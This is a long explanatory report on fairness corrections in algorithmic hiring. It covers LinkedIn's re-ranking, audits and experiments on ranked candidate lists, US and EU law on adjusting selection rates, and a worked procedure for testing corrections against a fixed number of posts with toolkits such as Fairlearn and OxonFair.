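|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum at every position | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew in the first 100 names | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | Within 1% of original |
| Messages accepted | – | Within 1% of original |

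Skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the first k names to its share of matching candidates, and the table uses whichever sex is worse off in each search. With natural logarithms, as in the paper's definition, −0.259 means that this group had about 77 per cent of its proportionate share of places, and −0.011 means 99 per cent. However, a worked example in the paper uses logarithms to base ten. If the published figures do too, the gap before re-ranking was much larger, with the worse-off sex at only 55 per cent of its proportionate share.

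The changes in messages were not statistically significant, and LinkedIn introduced the re-ranking for all recruiters worldwide. The correction did not noticeably reduce use of the service, but the results don't show whether women benefited, because Geyik and colleagues report neither how many messages went to women nor who was hired. Yu and Saint-Jacques, who worked at LinkedIn when they wrote their paper, distinguish between an opportunity, such as a place in a ranking, and an outcome, which also depends on what people do. In these terms, the 2018 test measured opportunities for women but not outcomes.

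### An outside audit of the rankings

LinkedIn's published results predate 2025, and newer data look less balanced. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates between December 2024 and May 2025, without LinkedIn's involvement. They inferred sex mainly from first names, and these inferences matched their own judgement of names and photographs in 95 per cent of the cases they checked.

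In nearly every search specific enough to show the full list of matching candidates, women were under-represented among the first 25 names. The gap had mostly disappeared by about the hundredth name, but the average skew at 25, 50, 75 and 100 names was still significantly worse than the −0.011 LinkedIn had reported.

Some imbalance at the top is unavoidable, because a group of five cannot be exactly 30 per cent women. Behzad and colleagues subtracted the smallest possible skew at each list length and still found women under-represented at the very top.

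LinkedIn's 2019 rule would not allow a gap larger than rounding requires, but the company may have changed its system since then. The auditors used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of the product that hides candidates too distant from the user's network. To limit this problem, they used 12 searches in which less than 1 per cent of candidates were hidden, but that is a small sample, and recruiters with the full product might see different lists. The audit is good evidence of what these users saw, but it cannot establish why they saw it.

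### How far recruiters read

An imbalance in the first 25 names matters most if recruiters rarely read further. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people about fairness at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. Ten were recruiters, who search a database of more than 160,000 CVs using a ranked list of suggestions and invite suitable people to apply.

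One recruiter expected the best candidates to be near the top of the list. Another said, "around CV number 20, I would get distracted". An HR manager described starting at the top and stopping after finding 30 qualified people, although the second page might contain just as many.

The number of suitable people also affects how carefully recruiters look. The HR manager found only nine people in the database for one specialist software job, few enough to review them all. For a receptionist's job, there can be so many that recruiters do not reach the end of the list. Recruiters also said that a heavy workload leaves less time for each job, so they overlook relevant people.

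These are the recollections of a few employees at one agency, where one of the two researchers works, and nobody measured how far down the lists they read. But they suggest that a recruiter who stops reading early can undo a correction, just as a score cutoff can. If the list is short and the recruiter reads all of it, the women the correction added would at least be considered.

### An experiment with 1,079 participants

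Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether people choose more women from a fairer list. They recruited 1,079 participants online to act as employers. Each participant saw three lists of ten candidates, one each for moving assistance, event staffing and shopping, and had to choose four people from each list in order of preference, so the number selected was fixed.

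The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. The researchers gave them new names but kept their actual numbers of completed tasks, reviews and reliability ratings. Every list had seven men and three women, and the researchers picked lists in which most of the women ranked low, so that a correction could move women up the list.

Each participant saw all three lists ordered by the same method: TaskRabbit's own ranking, random ordering, or a fair ranking made with LinkedIn's algorithm. The fair ranking had a target of 42 per cent women, which was their share of TaskRabbit workers, and put the three women in second, fourth and sixth place.

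| Women's share of choices | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving: first choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving: all four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing: first choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing: all four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping: first choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping: all four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

The fair ranking affected employers' first choices much more than their full set of four, so the correction would have made more difference to an employer with one post than to one with four. For moving jobs, it raised the average number of women among the four from 0.93 to 1.14, or about one extra woman for every five employers.

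A random order produced much of the same improvement for moving and shopping jobs, so part of the fair ranking's benefit came from no longer placing the women near the bottom.

The results also depended on the candidates. The next table gives women's share of all four choices under TaskRabbit's order and under the fair ranking.

| Candidates on the list | Moving | Event staffing | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
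| Men had completed far more tasks | 16.5% → 18.4% | 18.4% → 22.9% | 19.7% → 25.8% |
| Women's records were as good or better | 41.4% → 45.5% | 49.2% → 46.9% | 46.7% → 48.7% |
| Similar records, women in the last three places | 11.9% → 21.6% | 22.1% → 27.5% | 19.0% → 24.1% |

For moving jobs, the fair ranking nearly doubled women's share when their records were similar to the men's, but it made little difference when the men had much more experience. Where women's records were strong, participants already chose them for close to half the places, and for event staffing their share fell slightly under the fair ranking. Sühr and colleagues treat these differences between lists as exploratory because they were not significant in every statistical test.

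Participants were less likely to choose women for moving jobs than for event staffing, even after the researchers accounted for rank and experience. To test whether this reflected participants' views of the job, the researchers also showed lists with the sexes swapped, so that three men competed with seven women. With the fair ranking, men received 30.9 per cent of choices for moving when they were the minority, compared with 28.5 per cent for women when they were the minority. For event staffing and shopping, women did better as the minority than men did. Correcting the ranking therefore did not remove preferences about who should do which job.

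The researchers read 100 of the longer explanations that participants gave for their choices. In about one in eight, participants said they had deliberately tried to balance men and women. Some had favoured one sex for one job and made up for it in another. If an employer balances the list and recruiters then also adjust for sex, the two adjustments could add up, or one could replace the other.

The participants had no real jobs to fill and spent about six minutes on the task. They saw all ten candidates on one page without scrolling. In a real search with hundreds of names, moving women up the list could matter more, because recruiters may never see the people further down.

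### Adding re-ranking to earlier corrections

None of these studies tests a combination of corrections with a fixed number of hires. Geyik and colleagues consider corrections to data and training complementary to re-ranking, which could then serve as a "fail-safe". However, their experiment compared re-ranked lists only with uncorrected ones. Parasurama and Ipeirotis tested their rules one at a time.

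LinkedIn's constraint nevertheless limits what an earlier correction could add, just as reserving posts for each group does. Re-ranking fixes women's share of any top section of the list, apart from rounding, so an earlier correction to the data or training cannot raise that share unless it changes which candidates count as matching the search. It can still change the order of candidates within each gender. An earlier correction should therefore be judged here, too, by whether it makes the scores more accurate, the test that follows from Cruz and Hardt's results.

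## Court cases and rules on adjusting selection rates

Several of the corrections described so far treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their race or sex, which can be illegal in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, prohibits disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. It also prohibits disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that applies equally to everyone excludes a larger share of one group and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job. An employer that tries to remove a disparate impact can therefore commit disparate treatment.

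### A favourable total after an unequal test

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court considered a two-stage promotion process in which the second stage reversed the gap left by the first. In December 1978, 329 employees of a Connecticut state agency took a written test for promotion to supervisor, and anyone who failed was eliminated. Black candidates scored an average of 6.7 points lower than white candidates, and the state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the effect of this difference.

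Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. More than a year later, about a month before trial, the state promoted 46 of the people who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio, Black to white |
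|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | – |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, out of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, out of all who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

If the state had chosen the 46 people at random from these 232, it would have promoted about five Black and 41 white candidates on average, and the ratio would have stayed at 0.68. The second stage gave Black candidates about six more promotions than a random draw would have.

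The state argued that this final result was a complete defence. The Court rejected this argument, five to four. Title VII forbids employers to classify applicants in ways that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities because of race. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, read this as protecting each person's chance to compete at each step. The 22 Black candidates who had failed gained nothing from the promotion of 11 others, so the state still had to show that the test measured skills needed for the job.

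Justice Powell argued in dissent that because the plaintiffs had used group figures to prove their case, the state should have been free to answer with group figures for the whole process. The objection is serious because disparate impact is visible only in group rates. But a process can unfairly reject some members of a group and favour others, and the final selection rate would not show it. Similarly, in the lottery example with 100 posts, women as a group gained posts while the women in the original pool lost some.

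Under *Teal*, reserved posts or a balanced final list do not excuse a screening model that rejects one group disproportionately and has no proven link to the job. The federal guidelines let agencies overlook a single component of a hiring process when the overall result was balanced, but Brennan pointed out that this was only a policy on when agencies would take action. Rejected applicants could still sue. The case concerned a pass-fail barrier, and it is less clear how the ruling applies to a score that recruiters weigh with other information and that excludes nobody by itself.

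### Fixed vacancies and discarded results

The second case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), involved a fixed number of posts. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams in 2003 for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had eight vacancies for lieutenants and seven for captains. Its "rule of three" required it to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers available, so only the top ten lieutenant candidates and the top nine captain candidates could be promoted immediately. Feldman and colleagues later tested their data correction on the exam results.

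| Exam and group | Took it | Passed | Eligible for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant: white | 43 | 25 (58.1%) | 10 (23.3%) |
| Lieutenant: Black | 19 | 6 (31.6%) | 0 |
| Lieutenant: Hispanic | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 0 |
| Captain: white | 25 | 16 (64.0%) | 7 (28.0%) |
| Captain: Black | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 0 |
| Captain: Hispanic | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 2 (25.0%) |

Black candidates passed both exams at a little over half the white rate, but because the number of posts was limited, none of the nine who passed ranked high enough for an immediate promotion. Ten names drawn at random from the 34 people who passed the lieutenant exam would all have been white only about once in 40 draws. The limit had the opposite effect on Hispanic captain candidates, who passed at 0.59 times the white rate but ranked high enough for promotion at 0.89 times the white rate, although the second figure rests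 on two people. The list was valid for two years, and later openings would have let the city consider at least three Black candidates for lieutenant.

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the test results, and others if it did not. The city threw the results out and promoted nobody. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed then sued. The trial court found no racial discrimination, reasoning that everyone got the same outcome. In effect, the city had levelled down, since cancelling the promotions benefited nobody.

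The Supreme Court ruled against the city, again by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, which was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low pass rates were enough for a plaintiff to start a case, but the city would have lost only if the exams were unrelated to the job or it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. The majority found no strong evidence of either.

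The city had proposed three alternatives, two of which closely resemble corrections in the technical literature. The numbers are in the full opinion, which is available on FindLaw.

- **New weights.** The written exam counted for 60 per cent of the score and the oral exam for 40. Weights of 30 and 70 would have brought two Black candidates within reach of the lieutenant posts and one within reach of the captain posts. Kennedy found no evidence that these weights were equally valid and added that changing them could well have been illegal.
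- **Banding.** The city argued that rounding scores to whole numbers and treating equal scores as ties would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for the open lieutenant and captain posts. The Court held that adopting this method after seeing the results, in order to raise minority scores, would have been illegal.
- **An assessment centre.** A consultant believed that observing candidates at typical job tasks would have had less impact. The Court considered this brief remark too little evidence.

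The first alternative is a small version of Cai's search for weights that produce an acceptable top group. If a college or employer ran such a search on its current applicants with racial targets, it would be doing what Kennedy warned against.

The records of both cases reliably show how many people each employer advanced at each stage and which adjustments the judges accepted, but they are poor evidence of whether an adjustment works. The *Teal* opinions do not report how the 46 new supervisors performed, and the justices in *Ricci* rejected the 30/70 weights without data on the officers those weights would have selected.

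### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

Kennedy's warnings about weights and banding are based on a provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. The provision forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Congress was reacting to within-group score conversion, often called "race norming". In the 1980s, many state employment offices used a federal aptitude test to decide whom to refer to employers. They converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other). Suppose a raw score of 60 is higher than 80 per cent of Black applicants' scores and 60 per cent of white applicants' scores. The office would report 80 for a Black applicant with that raw score and 60 for a white applicant. If an employer then took everyone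 with a reported score above 80, it would select the top fifth of each group, which is demographic parity.

In 1989, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that score adjustments continue because the test's errors screened out a larger share of capable minority applicants than of other capable applicants. The committee's reasoning is close to the argument for equal opportunity, but Congress still banned the adjustments.

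Separate thresholds and within-group percentiles are two versions of the same method, because taking everyone above the 80th percentile of each group means using a different raw cutoff for each. The ban therefore rules out some of the most effective corrections in the experiments, including Cruz and Hardt's group thresholds and Rodolfa and colleagues' merged lists.

| Correction | Use of race or sex | Position under the 1991 ban |
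|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Different cutoff for each group | Barred |
| Merged within-group rankings | Scores converted within each group | Barred |
| Reject option classification | Results near the threshold changed by group | Barred |
| Feldman's data edit | Inputs converted within each group | Doubtful, especially if an input is a test score |
| Training constraint | Groups used only in training | Disputed |
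| One lower threshold for everyone | None | Safest if the employer sets it in advance |

The table assumes that the model's score counts as an employment-related test. Title VII does not define the term, so an employer might argue that a score calculated from a résumé is not one. Even if the argument succeeded, the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply to an employer that changed applicants' scores by race or sex.

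The last row is also less certain than it looks. Connecticut apparently lowered its pass mark for everyone because of the racial gap, and nobody challenged this in *Teal*. But since *Ricci*, an employer that lowers a common threshold after seeing the results, to change the racial make-up of those who pass, runs a similar risk to one that adopts banding.

### The dispute over training

A model trained under a fairness constraint can score applicants without data on their race or sex. In that case, the employer applies the same model and threshold to everyone and doesn't alter any individual's result. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough to make the practice lawful.

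*Ricci* offers some support for such corrections. Kennedy wrote that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The majority also described favourably how the company that wrote the New Haven exams had deliberately oversampled minority firefighters when it studied what the jobs involved, so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. Giving minority examples more weight in training data is similar to this oversampling, although the exam company wanted better information about the job, whereas a parity constraint is meant to adjust the selection rates directly.

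By contrast, Justice Scalia argued in his separate opinion in *Ricci* that an employer that avoids a quota but intentionally designs its hiring to reach the same end still discriminates, "just one step up the chain". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel similarly argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. This would cover a training constraint that never uses an applicant's race. The office also cited an appeals court that applied the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex.

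Legal scholars have defended training corrections on two grounds. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Pauline Kim, 2022) argues that many ways of taking race into account when building a model do not treat any individual worse, so they need no special justification. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Jason Bent, 2020) defends fairness constraints as a form of voluntary affirmative action, which the Supreme Court permitted within limits in 1979 and 1987. The second defence is weaker now that the Office of Legal Counsel accepts race-based decisions only as a remedy for specific past discrimination.

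A training correction is probably easier to defend when it applies only to future applicants, because it then takes no result away from anyone. Retraining a model to replace an unwelcome list comes close to what New Haven did. A correction is probably also easier to defend if the employer adopts it because the corrected model predicts performance better, since that reason does not depend on racial balance.

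### Federal enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies now largely oppose disparate-impact claims. President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June 2026 that the federal selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. It argues that the guidelines push employers towards racial quotas by threatening them with liability for unequal results alone.

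The opinion would change each step of a disparate-impact case. Employers would have to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and similar requirements would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. Plaintiffs would have to prove that a particular practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. In *Ricci*, the Court said a plaintiff needs to show such an alternative only after the employer proves that its practice is job-related.

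The opinion fits poorly with *Teal* on intent. It treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, while Brennan told Connecticut that intent was not at issue. The opinion is closer to *Teal* on causation, since both require looking at the particular step that produced the gap.

The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind courts. It does not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), defends the older approach. She argues that the law's basic question, whether a screening device measures what the job requires, applies equally well to a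 machine that scores résumés.

The EEOC also plans to withdraw the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected in its agenda that it would take final action on the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The EEOC says the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

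If the withdrawal takes effect, the four-fifths rule will lose its main official support, but the legal test in Title VII will not change. The EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the four-fifths figure was always a guide to enforcement. Plaintiffs can still present selection rates and significance tests in court. Employers that keep a ratio above 0.8 by adjusting results by race would face the greater risk, since the disparate-treatment rules and the 1991 ban remain in force.

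### New York City's audits

New York City requires employers to measure selection rates but sets no target for them. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use this software only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

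The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines the calculation. For a tool that sorts people, the auditor divides the number in each group whom the tool moves forward, or places in a given class, by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, and does this for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The audit therefore describes the pool and does not have to include the recruiter's shortlist or the final hires. An employer can still use a tool with a very low ratio once it has published the result.

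For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison is a poor guide when the employer selects few applicants. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same median, but the standard deviation of the women's scores is four-fifths that of the men's. The audit ratio would be 1. But if the employer interviews the top 5 per cent of all applicants, it will invite about 6.9 per cent of the men and 3.2 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.46.

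### European Union rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. The Act sets no parity ratio and does not specify the hiring stage at which to measure one. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems until December 2027 at the latest. EU discrimination law already binds employers.

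EU law gives employers more room than Title VII does to favour an under-represented group, a practice known as positive action. The EU's Court of Justice has set the limits in a series of cases about women in public employment.

| Case | Rule under challenge | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | An equally qualified woman automatically gets the post | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tip the balance | Lawful |
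| *Badeck* (2000) | At least as many women as men, or all the women, get an interview if they meet the requirements | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman gets the post ahead of a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

An employer in the EU may thus have more freedom to balance its interviews than its hires. The rule in *Badeck* resembles the equal shortlist that Parasurama and Ipeirotis studied, and their results suggest that it may still lead to fewer women than men being hired. At the final stage, the employer may give preference only between equally qualified candidates. Exact ties are rare when scores have several decimal places, so the preference will seldom change a decision. It matters more if the employer treats small differences in score as ties, which is often reasonable because the scores are imprecise.

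The EU applies the same tie-break to company boards, which have a fixed number of seats. A 2022 directive gave large listed companies until 30 June 2026 to fill at least 40 per cent of non-executive director posts, or 33 per cent of all director posts, with members of the under-represented sex. Companies that miss the target must change how they select candidates and, when two candidates are equally qualified, normally choose the one from the under-represented sex.

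## What to check before adding another correction

If a corrected model still approves fewer women than men, a developer can usually narrow the gap with one more correction. Whether more women would then be hired depends on how the pool of approved applicants is cut to the number of posts. The employer can check this beforehand by testing the correction on past applicants' records, without changing anyone's result.

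### The procedure

1. **Write down the capacity and the stage where it applies.** The correction has to survive the step that turns away people the model has approved, whether that step fills 35 interviews or 100 posts. The developer should also record the capacity as a share of applicants, because test sets are smaller than real hiring rounds. If 2,000 people apply for 100 posts and the test uses 600 of them, it should select 30. Selecting 100 would raise the selection rate from 5 to 17 per cent, and the gap between groups can be quite different there.

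2. **Record how the current system performs.** The record needs each group's approval rate, the overall rate and the AUC within each group. Without the overall rate, nobody can tell later whether a gap closed because the pool grew. The AUC is needed for each group because, as Goethals and colleagues point out, a correction can produce the best ranking for one group and not for another. All these figures should come from records that played no part in training. Delaney and colleagues trained a decision tree on Adult Income with a Fairlearn correction at default settings. The tree made no errors on its training data, so it had no gap in equal opportunity there, but on new data the gap was 8.8 percentage points.

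3. **Test the new correction alone, then on top of the existing ones.** The first test shows whether the new correction works, and the second whether it adds anything to what is already there. If the system already has two corrections, it is also worth removing each in turn, because a combination can do worse than one of its parts, as it did on the Irish health data.

4. **Cut every version to the same capacity by the rule that will really be used.** A lottery keeps the pool's parity ratio on average, while a ranking by unchanged scores can cancel the correction. If recruiters choose by judgement, the employer can give them past applications from each version's pool without revealing which version produced them.

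5. **Compare final selection rates, precision and the people who changed places.** Two versions can hire equally many women and still hire different women. Goethals and colleagues connect this to research on "predictive multiplicity", which studies models that are about equally accurate but decide differently about individuals. Researchers disagree on whether such arbitrariness is a problem in itself, but an employer should at least know how many people it affects.

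6. **Repeat the comparison on resampled data.** The developer draws a new training set from the old one with replacement, retrains every version and makes the cut again, perhaps 200 times. Each repeat should record the difference between versions, because an unusual sample tends to affect all of them in the same direction. The release notes for Fairlearn's *v0.10.0* announce a resampling function for its fairness measures. That function starts from finished predictions, so it leaves out the variation that comes from retraining, and it does not repeat the cut.

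7. **Confirm that the adjustment is lawful.** US law bars group cutoffs on employment tests, so a lawyer should see the plan before anyone builds it and the final version before launch. Fairlearn's *Threshold optimizer*, a page of its user guide, warns that separate thresholds might also count as direct discrimination under EU law. Delaney and colleagues likewise describe their own toolkit as performing a form of positive discrimination.

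### A worked audit

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for 100 posts, and the employer hires the highest scorers. The current system has a data correction, and a developer proposes adding a training correction. All figures are invented.

| | Current system | New correction alone | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 300 (30.0%) | 290 (29.0%) | 320 (32.0%) |
| Women approved | 210 (21.0%) | 232 (23.2%) | 288 (28.8%) |
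| Overall rate | 25.5% | 26.1% | 30.4% |
| Parity ratio in the pool | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AUC among men, among women | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.77, 0.76 |
| Men hired | 58 | 61 | 59 |
| Women hired | 42 | 39 | 41 |
| Final parity ratio | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Qualified people hired | 72 | 71 | 67 |
| Hires the current system would not have made | – | 15 | 22 |

After the cut, the version with both corrections hires one fewer woman and five fewer qualified people than the current system. This is despite looking best by a wide margin in the pool, where its parity ratio is 0.90, up from 0.70, and it approves 78 more women.

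The 22 people who lose a post are 10 men and 12 women, and their replacements are 11 men and 11 women. Apart from one post that moves from a woman to a man, the second correction has only exchanged men for other men and women for other women. Of those who lose a post, 17 are qualified, compared with 12 of their replacements. AUC is also lower in both groups, so the second correction has made the ranking worse.

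Suppose the developer repeats the comparison 200 times. In 90 per cent of the repeats, the change in the number of women hired lies between five fewer and four more, and in 185 of the 200, the combined version hires fewer qualified people. A small gain for women is still possible, but the evidence for a loss of quality is much stronger. The employer should therefore reject the addition and, because the new correction is no better on its own, keep the current system.

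The labels could be wrong about who is qualified. Only 44 people gain or lose a post, so the employer could check their labels by having assessors reread those applications without names and without knowing which version chose each person.

The decision would be harder under a different cutting rule, such as a lottery. The current pool has 240 qualified people out of 510, and the larger pool has 246 out of 608. If the employer filled the posts by lottery, it could expect to hire about 41 women and 47 qualified people from the current pool, or about 47 women and 40 qualified people from the larger one. The added correction would then help women but reduce qualified hires by nearly seven. Even without that correction, though, the lottery would produce 25 fewer qualified hires than using the scores.

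### Alternatives to another correction

The employer in this example still hires 58 men and 42 women. It has several other ways to act on that gap.

| Alternative | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an earlier correction | A version without it does at least as well after the cut | May leave the gap as it is |
| Change the cutting rule | The pool is balanced but the hires are not | Legal risk if the employer does it after seeing results |
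| Set thresholds for the known capacity | The scores rank people well within each group | US law bars separate thresholds |
| Widen recruitment | Few qualified women apply | Slow, and the parity ratio may not change |
| Improve the assessment | Scores are less accurate for one group, or labels are unreliable | Takes time and new data |
| Add posts | Good candidates narrowly miss out and there is money to hire them | May leave the gap as it is |

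Removing a correction is the easiest of these to try. If the uncorrected model hired 57 men and 43 women, and 73 of the 100 hires were qualified, the data correction would have no visible benefit and the employer could drop it.

Changing the rule for cutting the list of candidates makes sense when the old rule relies on score differences that mean little. If candidates ranked 60th and 160th have nearly the same score, the employer could interview the top 200 and hire based on the interviews, using one standard for everyone. Re-ranking the list by sex, as Geyik and colleagues did at LinkedIn, affects the outcome more directly, but it carries more legal risk in a US hiring decision.

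With separate thresholds set for 100 posts, the employer would hire the top 50 men and the top 50 women, which moves eight posts from men to women. With a single threshold for 100 posts, the employer would hire the same 58 men and 42 women as before, but nobody would have to improvise a second cut. Singh and colleagues warn that when a model selects more people than an organisation can handle, the result is ad hoc rationing. They also note that a threshold is easy to move when capacity changes, whereas a correction built into the training requires a new model.

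Recruitment can change who gets hired without changing any fairness measure. Suppose 1,500 men and 500 women apply for the 100 posts and the employer hires 5 per cent of each group, or 75 men and 25 women. If another 500 equally qualified women apply, the rate falls to 4 per cent for both groups and the employer hires 60 men and 40 women. The parity ratio is 1 in both cases, so an employer that wants more women on its staff has to record the number of women hired as well as the hiring rates.

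If the AUC is 0.81 among men and 0.65 among women, for example, the right remedy is a better assessment. Moving a threshold cannot add the information missing from the women's scores, but a work sample or a structured interview might. Delaney and colleagues say that fairness software should be a final step after correcting bias and errors in how the data were collected, not a "sticking plaster".

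Adding posts closes the gap only if women get them. It would take 16 more posts, all for women, to bring women's hiring rate up to men's, and reserving posts for women may be illegal. If the employer instead continued down the ranking and the split between men and women stayed about the same, nine of the 16 posts would go to men and seven to women, and the parity ratio would rise only from 0.72 to 0.73.

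### Capacity limits in fairness toolkits

Some fairness software can apply the capacity limit directly. OxonFair, the toolkit by Delaney and colleagues, tries many combinations of group thresholds and keeps the one that does best on a chosen objective while respecting a limit. For 100 posts and 2,000 applicants, the limit is 0.05, and this call produces demographic parity:

`fit(gm.pos_pred_rate.min, gm.pos_pred_rate, 0.05, greater_is_better_const=False)`

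The first argument is the objective the program maximizes, here the lowest selection rate of any group. The second and third set a threshold of 5 per cent for the overall selection rate, and the last makes this threshold a maximum. Replacing the first argument with `gm.recall.min` gives equal opportunity.

The limit applies to the data the program used to choose the thresholds, so the number of people selected from new applicants will vary. Even if the thresholds are right on average, a 5 per cent selection rate among 2,000 new applicants will produce about 80 to 120 selections in 19 rounds out of 20. The employer therefore still needs a rule for the last few places. It should also check the rate the program achieved, because OxonFair returns the closest solution it can find when none meets the limit.

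Fairlearn's threshold optimiser has no limit on the number of hires. The package listing piwheels' *fairlearn* dates version 0.14.0 to June 2026. The current documentation describes constraints that make rates equal across groups and, since version 0.13.0, a tolerance for the remaining gap. It also lists "selection rate" as an objective, which the optimiser maximises. Under demographic parity, this objective would lead the optimiser to approve everyone.

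The optimiser can also choose at random between two thresholds for the same group. In the user guide's example, which predicts hospital readmission, women with scores above 0.110 always get a positive prediction, and those with scores between 0.096 and 0.110 have a 37 per cent chance of one. Two runs on the same applicants can therefore select different people, so an auditor should fix the random seed before counting whose result changed. Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, an older page of the guide, lists only group fairness constraints for the library's training corrections.

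AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) has one correction that fixes the number selected, deterministic re-ranking, which builds candidate lists. It is one of the four output methods listed in AIF360's *Algorithms*. According to the documentation, the user must set the length of the list and each group's share of it in advance, while OxonFair calculates the shares from the fairness rule. AIF360's version of reject option classification has default bounds of −0.05 and 0.05, but these apply to the difference between groups and do not fix the number of approvals.

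| Tool | What the user can limit | Fixes the number selected? |
|---|---|---|
| OxonFair | Overall selection rate | Yes, as a maximum share |
| Fairlearn threshold optimiser | Gap between groups | No |
| AI Fairness 360 reject option classification | Gap between groups | No |
| AI Fairness 360 deterministic re-ranking | Length of the list and each group's share | Yes, as a number |

A developer who uses a tool without a limit can still export the scores and make the cut separately, as the procedure above requires.

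### What developers use

Two surveys of open-source software give some idea of which corrections are in use. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 public GitHub projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. Some were learning exercises, and others addressed practical problems in areas such as law, business and health care. The practical projects used 13 types of correction between them. Training corrections were the most common, especially those that put a fairness constraint on the model.

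The second survey, *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025), covers 62 tools. Half could both detect and reduce bias, mostly during training, and only 32 per cent were actively maintained. An employer that builds a correction into its hiring system should therefore check that someone still maintains the software.

Training constraints are popular, but they may do nothing to balance a hiring list of fixed length, as in the Kansas mental health programme. Das and colleagues also read 4,212 messages in which users and developers of the libraries discussed problems, and found that users generally lacked the expertise to validate their results after applying a correction.

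Neither survey's main findings cover how often a project combines corrections. Projects on GitHub may also differ from employers' and vendors' private systems, so it is unknown how many hiring models use two or three corrections at once.

### When to stop

An employer should decide what counts as success before seeing any results. It might require at least five more women among the 100 hires and accept a loss of no more than two qualified people. It should not add a correction that misses this target after the cut, however much the correction improves the pool.

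Testing many versions also raises the chance that a useless correction will appear to help. If 20 useless corrections each have a 5 per cent chance of appearing to help, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to help is 64 per cent. The developer should therefore confirm the best-performing version on records set aside for this purpose. If the gain disappears on those records, the developer has reason to stop searching and consider the alternatives.

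It also makes sense to stop when the remaining gap is too small to distinguish from chance. If the 100 posts in the worked example were filled by drawing applicants at random, a split at least as uneven as 58–42 would occur about one time in eight. Adjusting the model further on the same records could fit it to chance variation. The gap may still be real, so the employer should keep collecting data. To detect a true 58–42 split four times out of five, it would need about 300 hires at the same selection rate, or three rounds like this one.

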